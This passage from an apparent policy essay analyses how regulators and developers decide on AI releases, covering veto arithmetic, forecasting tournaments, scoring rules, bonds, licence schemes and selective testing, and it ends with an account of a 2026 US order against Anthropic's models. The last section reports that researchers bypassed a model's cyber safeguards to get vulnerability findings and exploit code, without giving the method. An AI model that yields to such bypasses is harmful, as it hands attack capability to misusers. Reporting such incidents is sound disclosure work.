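The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. Suppose a developer needs approval from five bodies, perhaps a regulator, an insurer, a hosting company and two foreign governments, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging a harmless system as harmful. At least one will block a harmless system 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues count this as a form of the curse. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

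The two cases are the ends of a range that economists have studied since the 1980s. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared polyarchies, where any of several decision-makers can approve a project, with hierarchies, where a project needs approval at every level. The way an organisation combines people's judgments affects how often it accepts bad projects and how often it rejects good ones.

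The table applies this to five parties that each make both kinds of mistake 10% of the time. The last column uses the running example and assumes that 3% of proposed systems are harmful.

| Who can release a system | Harmful systems released | Harmless systems released | Average net gain per proposed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | Almost 100% | −2.5 |
| One named party | 10% | 90% | 5.8 |
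| Any three of the five | 0.9% | 99.1% | 9.4 |
| Only all five together | 0.001% | 59% | 5.7 |

Letting any one of five parties release a system on its own is worse than banning every release, even though each party is right 90% of the time. Requiring all five to agree prevents nearly all the harm, but it blocks so many good systems that the result is no better than giving the decision to one party. A majority vote brings the highest net gain because at least three parties must be wrong about the same system for the vote to release a harmful one or block a good one.

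More reviewers also cost more. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) weighed the benefit of extra evaluations against their cost to find the best committee size and level of consensus. If each review in the example cost 1 and reviewers voted by majority, the net gain per system would be 4.8 with one reviewer, 5.6 with three and 4.4 with five, so three would be the best of these sizes.

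The case against unilateral action depends on the size of the possible harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not support their principle, since mavericks have often brought progress that their contemporaries opposed. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most people with the same access presumably thought it wrong to do so. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critic's essay, uses this concession to argue against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember unilateral successes better than failures, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more extreme.

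Both sides could be right about different kinds of action. If a harmful release lost only 20 in the example, letting any one party release would gain 9.6 on average, compared with 8.7 if one named party decided. It may well be safe to let mavericks take actions that can do a lot of good and only limited harm. When the possible loss is 100 times the benefit, a few historical successes are poor grounds for the same policy.

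### Mistakes that parties share

The figures in the table are based on the assumption that the five parties make their mistakes independently. Parties that work from the same test report may instead make the same mistakes.

If the five always made the same mistakes, every row of the table would match the results for one named party, with a net gain of 5.8. Shared errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, because a fifth developer adds no new chance of a mistake, but they also remove the protection of a vote.

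A little overlap removes most of that protection. Suppose half of each party's mistakes about harmful systems come from a flaw in the evidence they all use, and the other half are independent. The chance that a majority releases a harmful system rises from 0.9% to 5.1%, while the chance that at least one party would release it falls from 41% to 28%. If three of the five ran their own tests, each still with a 10% error rate, the majority's chance of releasing a harmful system would fall to about 2%. Adding another five reviewers who read the same report would leave it at about 5%.

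### A record of rare harms

Checking each party's forecasts against events would expose mistaken confidence, but it takes a long record when the harm is rare. Each release without an accident favours the developer's estimate of 0.2% over the regulator's 3% by a factor of only 0.998/0.97, or about 1.03. About 105 comparable, independent releases without an accident would be needed to favour the developer's estimate by 20 to 1. At one major release a month, that would take almost nine years, during which the systems would change so much that the early ones would provide little evidence about the later ones.

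The dispute could be even harder to settle if the alternative to 0.2% were closer to it. It would take about 370 harm-free releases for the evidence to favour 0.2% over 1%, the release threshold, by 20 to 1.

A single accident favours the regulator's estimate by 15 to 1, which cancels the evidence from about 95 harm-free releases. But gathering evidence by releasing the system could be ruinous. If the regulator is right, 105 releases would bring benefits of 1,050 and an expected loss of 3,150, with about a 96% chance of at least one accident.

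Forecasting tournaments try to test forecasts faster by asking many questions at once. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) quotes Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock, who wrote in 2013 that nobody had worked out how to design a tournament that tests probabilities below 1%, and who doubted that anyone would live long enough to run one. The developer's 0.2% is in that range.

The usual way of scoring forecasts in tournaments makes the problem worse. It takes the squared error, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 0.2%, saying 3% worsens a forecaster's average score by (0.03 − 0.002)², or less than 0.001. Saying 52.8% when the true probability is 50% worsens it by the same amount. The first mistake would reverse the decision about release in the running example, while the second would rarely matter. A party can therefore score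 very well in a tournament and be badly wrong about the one probability that an official needs.

Even on ordinary questions, the winner of a prediction tournament may not be among the best forecasters. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate ones never won.

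A less accurate forecaster can win a contest because the best forecasters give almost the same answers and so get almost the same score. Less accurate contestants' scores vary more, and a few of them get lucky. If every event has a 50% chance, a perfect forecaster answers 50% each time and scores exactly 25 over 100 questions, where lower is better. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random expects to score 26, but has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. Among hundreds of such contestants, some almost certainly will.

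Comparing two forecasters directly is less misleading. In Aldous's simulations, a contestant with a typical error of 10 points beat one with an error of 15 points about three-quarters of the time. His paradox was also weaker when even the best contestants made sizeable errors. He warns, too, that real forecasters probably share more of their mistakes than his simulated ones did. Still, the result is a reason not to give deployment authority to whoever comes top of a large field.

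### Near-misses and other substitutes

If the harm is too rare to count, an official could count near-misses, such as faults that a safeguard caught. Suppose both sides agree that every accident starts as a serious fault and that one serious fault in ten becomes an accident. The developer's estimate then implies a serious fault in 2% of releases, and the regulator's implies a serious fault in 30%. Nine releases without a serious fault would favour the developer's estimate by about 20 to 1. If the official counted only accidents, it would take 105 releases without one to reach the same odds.

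Counting near-misses can settle the dispute only if the two sides agree on how often a fault becomes an accident, and they may disagree about that. The developer might expect serious faults in 30% of releases, as the regulator does, but think that its safeguards stop all but one in 150 of them from causing an accident. Both sides would then predict the same number of near-misses. The developer would see each one as a safeguard that worked, while the regulator would see a system that nearly failed. Deliberately planted faults would test the safeguards directly, although they may be easier to catch than unexpected ones.

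Short-run forecasts are another substitute, since a party that predicts next year's events well might also be better at judging dangers that would take decades to appear. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to judging existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Feedback on these risks is slow, and it is hard to find short-run events that reliably stand in for the long-run ones.

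### What a tournament on catastrophic risk found

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) describes an attempt to compare these kinds of knowledge. From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together domain experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-run predictions). The 169 participants forecast events related to AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, some within two years and others as late as 2100.

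Participants exchanged arguments as well as forecasts, and could revise their estimates after seeing what other groups thought. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For some questions, they also rewarded participants for predicting what others would say. This gave people a reason to take distant questions seriously, but people can predict others' opinions well without knowing whether those opinions are right.

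Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a disagreement between experts and superforecasters over the risk that AI would cause human extinction. The experts gave much higher estimates, and months of debate moved neither side very far, although the organisers had hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce agreement. This resembles the hard case in which a developer and a regulator have read the same file and still disagree, except that the participants had no product to sell.

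By 2025, some of the short-run questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
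| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on the same advance in language models. If they count as only one piece of evidence, the ratio is between 2 and 4 to 1. The outcomes also concern what AI can do, and somebody who underestimated its abilities might still be right that the danger is small. The experts' better forecasts therefore give only limited support to their estimates of extinction risk.

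Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and the small differences between groups were not statistically significant. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts' forecasts were further off. For instance, the superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

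Individual participants easily outperformed educated members of the public, but they failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. Questions like these would also make it easy for a complacent party to build a good record, since someone who always predicts no accident will look accurate until an accident happens.

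The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical participant's forecast by about one standard deviation, a large improvement, but it still didn't beat the trend. An official who can't tell which forecaster is best may therefore do better to use the median of many forecasts than to pick one.

The most important finding for deployment authority is that participants' short-run accuracy did not predict their views on catastrophic risk. Its correlations with their estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. An official who picked the most accurate quarter of the participants would have learned very little about whether to believe the higher or the lower estimates.

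Short-run skill could still be useful for judging catastrophes. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and 38 questions are too few to rank people reliably, so a modest link could have gone unnoticed. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the tournament's forecasts as the gold standard for estimating the future risk of biological catastrophes. They may be the best estimates available, but the two groups disagree. Either the high or the low estimates may be better, and the later results can't show which.

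The next large set of questions will have answers in 2030, which will show whether people who forecast well over eight years hold different views on catastrophic risk from those who don't. Until then, an official can have reason to exclude a party with a poor short-run record, but little reason to give the decision to one of several parties with good ones.

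## Can a regulator get an honest risk estimate from a party with a stake in the decision?

Comparing parties by their past forecasts helps only if they report what they believe. A developer that gains 10 from a release has a reason to report a low risk, and under cheap talk it faces no penalty for a false report. A regulator can penalize false reports by charging the developer for inaccurate forecasts or by making its licence depend on evidence.

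### Charging for inaccuracy

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. It is strictly proper if a forecaster with no other stake expects to do best by reporting its true belief, and does worse with any other report. The best-known example is the quadratic score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared error that forecasting tournaments use, charged as a penalty. Someone who believes *p* and reports *q* expects to pay

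*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if the report matches the belief.

This score barely penalizes errors about small probabilities, including deliberate ones. In the running example, a developer that believes the risk is 3% must report 1% or less to be allowed to release. Reporting 1% adds (0.03 − 0.01)², or 0.0004, to its average penalty before any scaling, while releasing gains the developer 10. The regulator would have to multiply the score by 25,000 to deter the lie. A developer that reported 1% would then owe about 24,500 after an accident, more than 24 times the harm.

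Even at this scale, the penalty deters lying only when the developer puts the risk at 3% or more. Deterring a developer that puts it at 2% would take a scale of 100,000, and at 1.1% it would take 10 million. No finite penalty makes every developer honest, although a lie at 1.1% does little damage, because a release at that risk has an expected net loss of only 1.

In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), Craig Boutilier designed scoring rules for experts who care about the decision their forecast will influence. His rules compensate for the expert's stake, so the score no longer has to outweigh it. Here, the regulator could charge the developer 10 for permission to release. The developer would then be indifferent to the decision, and even a small score would keep it honest. But the regulator has to know what release is worth to the developer. If it charged 9, the remaining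 stake of 1 would still require a scale of 2,500. The regulator would also have to return the money regardless of the decision, or nobody would have a reason to build the system.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

The figure of 25,000 depends on the regulator scoring both the honest report and the false one. In practice, a report of 3% blocks the release, so there is no outcome to compare it with. The regulator has to decide in advance what to charge in that case.

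If the scoring rule charges nothing to developers that stay off the market, a developer that lies to enter it risks the whole penalty, while an honest one that stays out risks none. A penalty scale of about 340 is then enough to deter a developer that believes the risk is 3% from lying, and a scale of about 1,010 deters every developer that puts the risk above 1%. At the larger scale, a developer that had reported 1% would owe about 990 after an accident, so the scoring rule is almost the same as liability for the harm.

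The same rule would distort the advice of an outside tester with no stake in the release. If she believes the risk is 0.2% and says so, the release goes ahead and she expects to pay about 2. If she reports 2% instead, the regulator blocks the release and she pays nothing, so she does best by advising against every release.

An expert can also gain by misleading a regulator who is choosing between two options. Suppose the regulator asks her how likely each of two safeguards, A and B, is to catch a planted fault, and plans to install the better one. She believes that A catches it 60% of the time and B 10%. If she says so, the regulator installs A and her average penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If she claims that A catches it only 5% of the time, the regulator installs B and never tests her claim about A. Her average penalty then falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, because B's failure is easier to predict.

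Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that if a decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats the options alike can guarantee honesty. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) describes a related conflict: when a regulator sets both the scoring rule and the approval rule, the approval rule that would maximise the regulator's welfare removes the incentive to be honest.

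### Random decisions and other ways round

Yiling Chen and Ian Kash showed in 2011 that a decision-maker can restore a forecaster's incentive to be honest by choosing at random, with at least a small chance of taking every option. The decision-maker then divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the option it took, a method that *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses. The score for an option with a 1% chance is therefore multiplied by 100 if that option is chosen, and the forecaster can't improve its average score by steering the decision. In some decision markets that work the same way, traders bet on what would happen under each option, and the market prices set the odds of choosing each one. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), the traders don't need to know the exact odds as long as they trust that every option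 could be chosen.

For a hazardous release, this means the regulator would sometimes release a system it had judged too dangerous. If it released 1% of the systems it would otherwise refuse, the expected loss per refusal would be 0.2 at a risk of 3%, but 4.9 at a risk of 50%. For those releases, the penalty scale would also grow from 25,000 to about 2.5 million. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out this tradeoff, in which a smaller chance of a bad decision makes the payments vary more and increases the worst-case loss. The regulator would also struggle to explain to victims why it had followed a lottery against its own judgment.

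*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) finds that a decision-maker can sometimes do without the lottery if several people report without seeing each other's reports. None of them knows which decision the combined reports will favor, and this uncertainty replaces the randomness of the lottery.

The regulator could instead score forecasts of a proxy, a related result that everyone will see whatever the regulator decides. An independent audit before the decision could provide one. Assume again that one serious fault in ten becomes an accident, so a 3% risk of harm implies a 30% chance that the system has a serious fault, and a 1% risk implies a 10% chance. If the audit finds every such fault, a developer that believes the chance of a fault is 30% but reports 10% adds (0.3 − 0.1)², or 0.04, to its average penalty. A scale of 250 is now enough to deter it, compared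 with 25,000 when the regulator scores the harm itself. The developer can still mislead the regulator about how often a fault becomes an accident, because the audit doesn't test that.

Competition between forecasters can help too. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) shows that a decision-maker can avoid Othman and Sandholm's result by using two or more forecasters, scoring them so that one's gain is always another's loss, and judging each option by the most favourable forecast anyone gives it. This method suits safety disputes poorly because the most favourable forecast of a release is the lowest risk estimate, so the regulator would act on the developer's 0.2% and disregard its own experts' 3%.

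In their work on decision scoring rules, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied an expert who recommends an option that the decision-maker then takes. They found that the expert has an incentive to advise honestly only if her payment resembles a share in the result. Suppose a release would bring society a benefit of 10 but might cause a harm of 1,000. An adviser who received 1% of society's gain or loss would expect to earn 0.08 from the release if the risk of harm were 0.2% and to lose 0.2 if it were 3%, so she would recommend the right decision in both cases. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a similar payment based on how good the recommended option turns out to be, which requires an outside outcome to judge it by. A developer that already collects the whole benefit would need to bear the whole harm to have the same incentive.

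### Bonds

A bond is a deposit that the developer forfeits if the harm occurs. As with full liability, a developer that believes the risk is 0.2% will pay a bond of 1,000, while one that believes the risk is 3% won't. A developer that pays therefore shows that it puts the risk below 1%. The regulator learns this before the release and already holds the money, so it doesn't have to worry that the developer will be unable to pay damages.

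The regulator could learn more by offering several bonds. Say it pays 5 to any developer that raises its bond from 1,000 to 3,000. A developer that puts the risk at *p* expects the larger bond to cost it an extra 2,000 × *p* on average, so only developers that put the risk below 0.25% will accept. With enough offers like this, the regulator could learn a developer's risk estimate as precisely as with a scoring rule.

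But a bond reveals only what a developer believes, and a developer that wrongly believes its risk is 0.2% will post the bond as readily as one that is right. Suppose there are 100 developers. Half have systems with a risk of 0.2%, and know it. The other half have systems with a risk of 3%, but ten of them believe their risk is 0.2%. If all 100 release, the average risk is 1.6%. A bond of 1,000 keeps out the 40 that know their systems are risky, and the average among the rest falls to about 0.67%, which makes their releases worthwhile overall. The ten mistaken developers account for three-quarters of the remaining accidents. If more than 20 of the 50 risky developers were mistaken, the average risk with the bond would be above 1%.

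*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) includes a bond in its design for governing AI agents already in operation. People affected by an agent spend a special currency to support or oppose it, and the agent receives computing power only while it has enough net support. The size of the owner's bond is one sign of the owner's confidence, along with track record, outside audits and the price of insurance.

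Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic or irreversible harm because they consider a market inappropriate for it. In their design, an outside body sets a safety ceiling that no amount of support can raise. The same caution applies to bonds in general. A bond can pay for repairs if a mistaken developer's system damages property, but if the harm is irreversible, forfeiting it punishes the developer without making good the loss.

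### Licences as bets on a test

A bond is a bet that settles only when the harm occurs, which may be too late. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) instead treats the application for approval as a bet on the test results.

In their example, a drug company can pay $10 million for a trial that an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing and an effective one an 80% chance. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug doesn't work expects to lose $5 million and won't apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to make $40 million from the same trial, so it has reason to apply. If 20 ineffective drugs were tested for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would be ineffective.

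In the general scheme, the regulator offers a set of licences, each capping what a company may earn after each possible test result. The company picks a licence, pays for the trial and gets whatever the result allows. The scheme deters bluffing if no licence lets a company with a bad product expect to earn more than the trial costs.

Dividing the payout of such a licence by the cost of the trial gives an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the product is bad. An e-value of 20 means that someone who bet 1 on the product being good, at odds that would be fair or unfavourable if it were bad, would now have 20.

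Bates and colleagues proved that when a regulator doesn't know how many applicants have bad products, the safest licences are those that a company with a bad product can't expect to profit from seeking. Any other licence does more harm than good once enough applicants have bad products. If the trial costs *C* and approval is worth *R*, a company with a good product will choose an all-or-nothing licence that a bad product has a *C*/*R* chance of winning. For a developer that pays 1 for tests and gains 10 from release, that chance is 10%. If release were worth 100, it would be 1%, so the more valuable a system is to its developer, the stricter the test must be.

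They applied this to three simplified versions of the FDA's standards for new drugs, assuming total trial costs of $50 million. The table shows what a company could expect to make by putting a placebo through the trials.

| Evidence required | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
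| One trial with a stronger result | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| One success in two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The two-trial standard deters bluffing for all but the most profitable drugs. The loosest standard does not deter it for a drug worth $10 billion. The FDA is usually stricter than that, but it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after only one of two trials had a statistically significant result. Companies also differ in how much risk they will take and what they know before a trial, and *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) shows that both affect how many bad products the regulator approves.

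### Developers that stop when the results look good

A developer that tests in stages can stop as soon as its results are favourable. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the scheme to deal with this. It uses a measure of evidence that starts at 1 and rises or falls with each result. If the product is bad, the measure's average is at most 1 no matter when the developer stops, and the chance that the measure ever reaches a level *a* is at most 1/*a*.

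The regulator can therefore promise rewards at several levels of evidence. A developer with a bad product earns at most *r*/*a* on average from a reward *r* at level *a*, so bluffing doesn't pay as long as the sum of *r*/*a* over all levels is no more than the cost of entry.

For example, suppose the tests in the running example cost 1. The regulator might allow release to a tenth of users, worth 1 to the developer, when the evidence reaches 4, and full release, worth another 9, when it reaches 12. These rewards use 1/4 and 9/12 of the budget, which add up to 1. A developer that knows its system is harmful can't expect to profit, whenever it chooses to stop testing. A developer with a good system can start earning before testing ends, though in this version the regulator can't take back a reward if later results are bad.

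### Rules that no licence can enforce

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines which rules for AI systems a regulator could enforce in this way. The regulator sees only how a system performs on a sample of test cases. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence that pays out according to the test results.

Compliant providers enter and non-compliant ones choose to stay away when a licensing scheme meets two conditions. Obedience means that a provider that breaks the rule can't expect to earn back its fee with any licence. Feasibility means that every provider that meets the rule can expect to profit from at least one licence.

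The non-compliant set contains every probability distribution of test results that counts as breaking the rule. Their main theorem is that licences satisfying both conditions exist if and only if this set is closed and convex. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, so a borderline system counts as non-compliant. Convex means that any mixture of two non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant.

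Rules with several criteria often fail the second requirement. For example, a rule might require error rates below 6% for each of two equally large groups of users. One model has an error rate of 2% for the first group and 8% for the second, while another has the opposite pattern. Both models break the rule. If the provider tosses a coin to decide which model answers each query, the error rate is 5% in both groups and the service complies.

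Licences can't reward the mixed service while excluding both of the models it combines, because its expected payout is the average of theirs. If the fee is 1 and a licence pays the mixed service 1.2 on average, at least one of the two bad models can also expect 1.2 or more, so its provider will enter. Refusing to reward the mixed service would keep that provider out, but it would also shut out an honest provider with a single model that has a 5% error rate in both groups, since the test results would look the same.

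Singh and colleagues regard the coin toss as evasion because neither model has improved. Whether they are right depends on the purpose of the rule. The coin toss satisfies a regulator that cares about the average error rate in each group, but not one that wants every answer to come from a model that works for both groups.

The regulator can prevent the evasion by treating all mixtures of bad models as bad. In this example, the two error rates would then have to add up to less than 6%, so a model with a 4% error rate in each group would fail even though it meets the original rule. Or the regulator could replace the two criteria with a single limit on the average error rate. This makes the non-compliant set convex, but a 6% limit would admit the model with an 8% error rate for one group.

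In a simulation, Singh and colleagues tested a provider that mixed three prohibited patterns of results in equal shares. The provider got a licence from a regulator that compared its results with each pattern separately, but not from one that also prohibited mixtures. In another experiment, two image models had to tell land birds from water birds. One often relied on the photograph's background and couldn't earn back its fee of 15. The other relied on it less, and its licence rose to the maximum of 250.

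### Developers that misjudge their own systems

Licences like these keep bad products out because their makers know the products are bad and choose not to apply. Singh and colleagues derive their result for providers that are certain how their systems will perform, and acknowledge that real providers may not be fully rational. A provider that overrates a bad system will pay the fee and enter anyway, while one that underrates a good system may stay out.

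Only the test itself protects against developers that are sincere but wrong. Suppose the tests cost a developer 1, release is worth 10 to it, and a harmful system passes 9% of the time while a harmless one always passes. A developer that knows its system is harmful doesn't apply, because its expected payoff of 0.9 is less than the cost of the tests, but one that mistakenly thinks its system is harmless still applies. If a fifth of applicants have made this mistake, about 2.2% of approved systems are harmful, more than twice the release threshold of 1%. To keep the share below that threshold, the test would have to catch about 96% of harmful systems.

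A test strict enough to deter developers who bluff may therefore be too lenient for overconfident ones. The licence conditions limit what a developer can expect to earn from a bad system, but not how much harm the system can do. Chugg and colleagues mention a related model, by Artola Velasco and others, in which the company is unsure of its own product and revises its opinion as results come in. Most developers of new technology are closer to that position.

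### Choosing which evidence the regulator sees

A developer can influence a regulator without lying if it can choose the test. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies a sender who picks a test to influence a receiver with a different prior. The sender has no private information, the receiver sees both the test and the result, and they agree on how likely each result is under each possible state of the world.

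Suppose a system might have one of two faults, either of which would certainly cause the harm. The regulator puts the chance of fault A at 2.5% and fault B at 0.5%, for a total risk of 3%. The developer puts A at 0.02% and B at 0.18%. It proposes a test that detects A perfectly and doesn't look for B. If the system passes, the regulator's risk estimate falls to about 0.5% and it allows the release. The developer has no reason to test for B, since a pass would gain it nothing and a failure would stop the release. So it tests for the fault it considers less likely, because the regulator is worried about that one.

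The regulator still gains from this by its own estimates, because it would otherwise have blocked the release. It expects a net gain of about 4.8, but a test for both faults would have given it an expected gain of 9.7. A regulator that chooses the test itself, or can refuse to decide until it has seen a second test, gets the larger gain.

Selective testing can benefit the sender even when the receiver is already more optimistic. In Alonso and Câmara's example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project whose value may be 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician expects 1.1 on average. The bureaucrat expects 1.7, and his effort equals the value he expects, so the politician thinks a full test would probably disappoint him and reduce his effort. The politician is 90% sure that the value isn't 1.5, while the bureaucrat is only 60% sure. A test that reveals only whether the value is 1.5 would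 raise the bureaucrat's estimate to 1.83 if it isn't, and lower it to 1.5 if it is. The politician therefore expects the test to raise the bureaucrat's effort to 1.8 on average.

"Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors" studies a sender, such as a developer, who chooses a test to influence a receiver, such as a regulator. When the receiver acts on an average estimate and there are at least three possible states of the world, some test benefits the sender for almost any pair of prior beliefs. Under the test that benefits the sender most, the sender thinks the results that help it are more likely than the receiver does. A regulator might therefore reasonably ask why a developer chose a particular test, even if the test is sound and the developer has reported everything it found.

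People may also withhold results to avoid an argument. Hoffmann, Khalmetski and Le Quement (2019), in *Disliking to disagree*, modelled someone who has evidence and doesn't want to seem to disagree with the person who receives it. When the sender in the model discloses only part of the evidence, that part tends to support the view of whichever of the two is more confident.

If an engineer puts the chance of a fault at 50% and a manager puts it at 5%, a bad test result that triples the odds of a fault would raise their estimates to 75% and about 14%. The gap between them would widen from 45 to 61 percentage points, and a good result of the same strength would narrow it to 23. An engineer who wants to reduce the disagreement would therefore share the good result and withhold the bad one. Hoffmann and colleagues found the same behaviour in games where people compete for authority or hope to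 influence a later decision, even if they don't mind disagreement. As a result, the most confident person in an organisation may be the last to hear evidence against their view.

### Advisers who exaggerate

Outside experts gain nothing from a release, but they have reputations to protect. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) showed that concern for reputation can distort forecasts in two directions.

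A forecaster who wants to look well informed may stay too close to the general opinion. Suppose everyone expects an audit to find 10 faults, but an expert has private evidence that points to 20. If she gives both figures equal weight, her best estimate is 15. She will look most skilful if people later believe that her private evidence was close to the truth, so she wants them to think it pointed to 15. An audience that takes her forecasts as honest would infer this from a forecast of 12.5, halfway between 10 and 15, so she reports 12.5. If the audience understands this motive, it corrects for it, but her forecasts then have to become vaguer, as in cheap talk.

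A contest with a single winner instead gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate whatever sets them apart, because a forecast near the general opinion has many close rivals and seldom wins alone. A regulator that consulted only the expert with the most striking record of predictions would encourage the same exaggeration.

Advisers who compete for clients also have a reason to overstate how sure they are. In experiments by Joseph Radzevick and Don Moore (2011), people guessed strangers' weights from photographs and could buy advice. Before choosing an adviser, they could see how confident each one was, but not the advice itself. More confident advisers attracted more buyers, and advisers who had to compete claimed increasing precision as the rounds went on. Buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before, but the advisers' confidence had a stronger effect on their choices.

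Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun (2013) found that the appeal of a confident adviser depends on what people know about the adviser's accuracy. When people could see how accurate advisers had been, they gave low ratings to those who were confident and wrong. When this information was missing or cost money, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying a confident adviser's performance record, even though confident advisers most needed checking.

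Guessing weights is very different from judging a dangerous technology, but a regulator that must wait years for a useful record on a rare harm is like the participants who had no feedback.

### Regulators have a stake too

Officials' risk estimates can be distorted too, because they expect more blame for an accident than for a useful product that never appeared. Alexander Schmidt, who led the FDA in the 1970s, complained that he couldn't find a single congressional hearing into the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count.

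An official might believe that the risk in the running example is 0.5%, which is low enough for release. The official would lose 50 in career damage if an accident followed approval, but only 0.1 by blocking a useful system. Approval has an expected personal loss of 0.25, so the official would be better off reporting a risk above 1% and blocking the release. A scoring rule wouldn't correct this, because a blocked system produces no outcome to score.

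Officials can also face pressure to decide faster when delay becomes visible. Daniel Carpenter (2002) found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when the disease had wealthier patient organisations and more press coverage. This pressure may correct the official's bias in some cases, but it favours patients who can draw attention to their disease.

Leah Isakov and colleagues (2019) tried to work out what standard a neutral regulator would set by weighing the harm of approving bad drugs against the harm of rejecting good ones. Bates and colleagues report that Isakov's team recommended giving an ineffective drug a 1% to 30% chance of passing, depending on the type of drug. The upper figure suggests that the usual standard is far too strict for some diseases. But a 30% chance would also encourage companies to test drugs they believe don't work. If a trial cost $50 million and approval were worth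 $1 billion, a company would expect to make $250 million by testing a placebo. A regulator that loosens an overly strict standard therefore still has to account for how companies will respond.

A regulator's refusal is easier to judge if the product is allowed elsewhere. The harm thalidomide caused in countries that sold it showed that the FDA was right to hold back approval in the early 1960s. An agency could record its risk estimate for every system it refuses, then compare those estimates with what happens wherever the systems are in use. The agency and the developer could also each forecast the findings of the same independent audit. Because the audit would be completed whether or not the agency approved the release, neither could avoid a bad score on its forecast by getting the decision it wanted.

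## What happened when governments and AI developers disagreed?

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about a model that was already on sale, and they had no agreed test for settling it. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two models that shared one underlying system. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

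At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The order was an export control, so it left Americans free to use the models. But Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government's authority over exports thus let it stop the whole release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted the model off the market for Americans too. That may be right, but it is an inference about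 motive. A company that could verify nationality would have lost only its foreign users. A law firm's note, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises AI developers to consider whether they need such checks.

### Two accounts of one bypass

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

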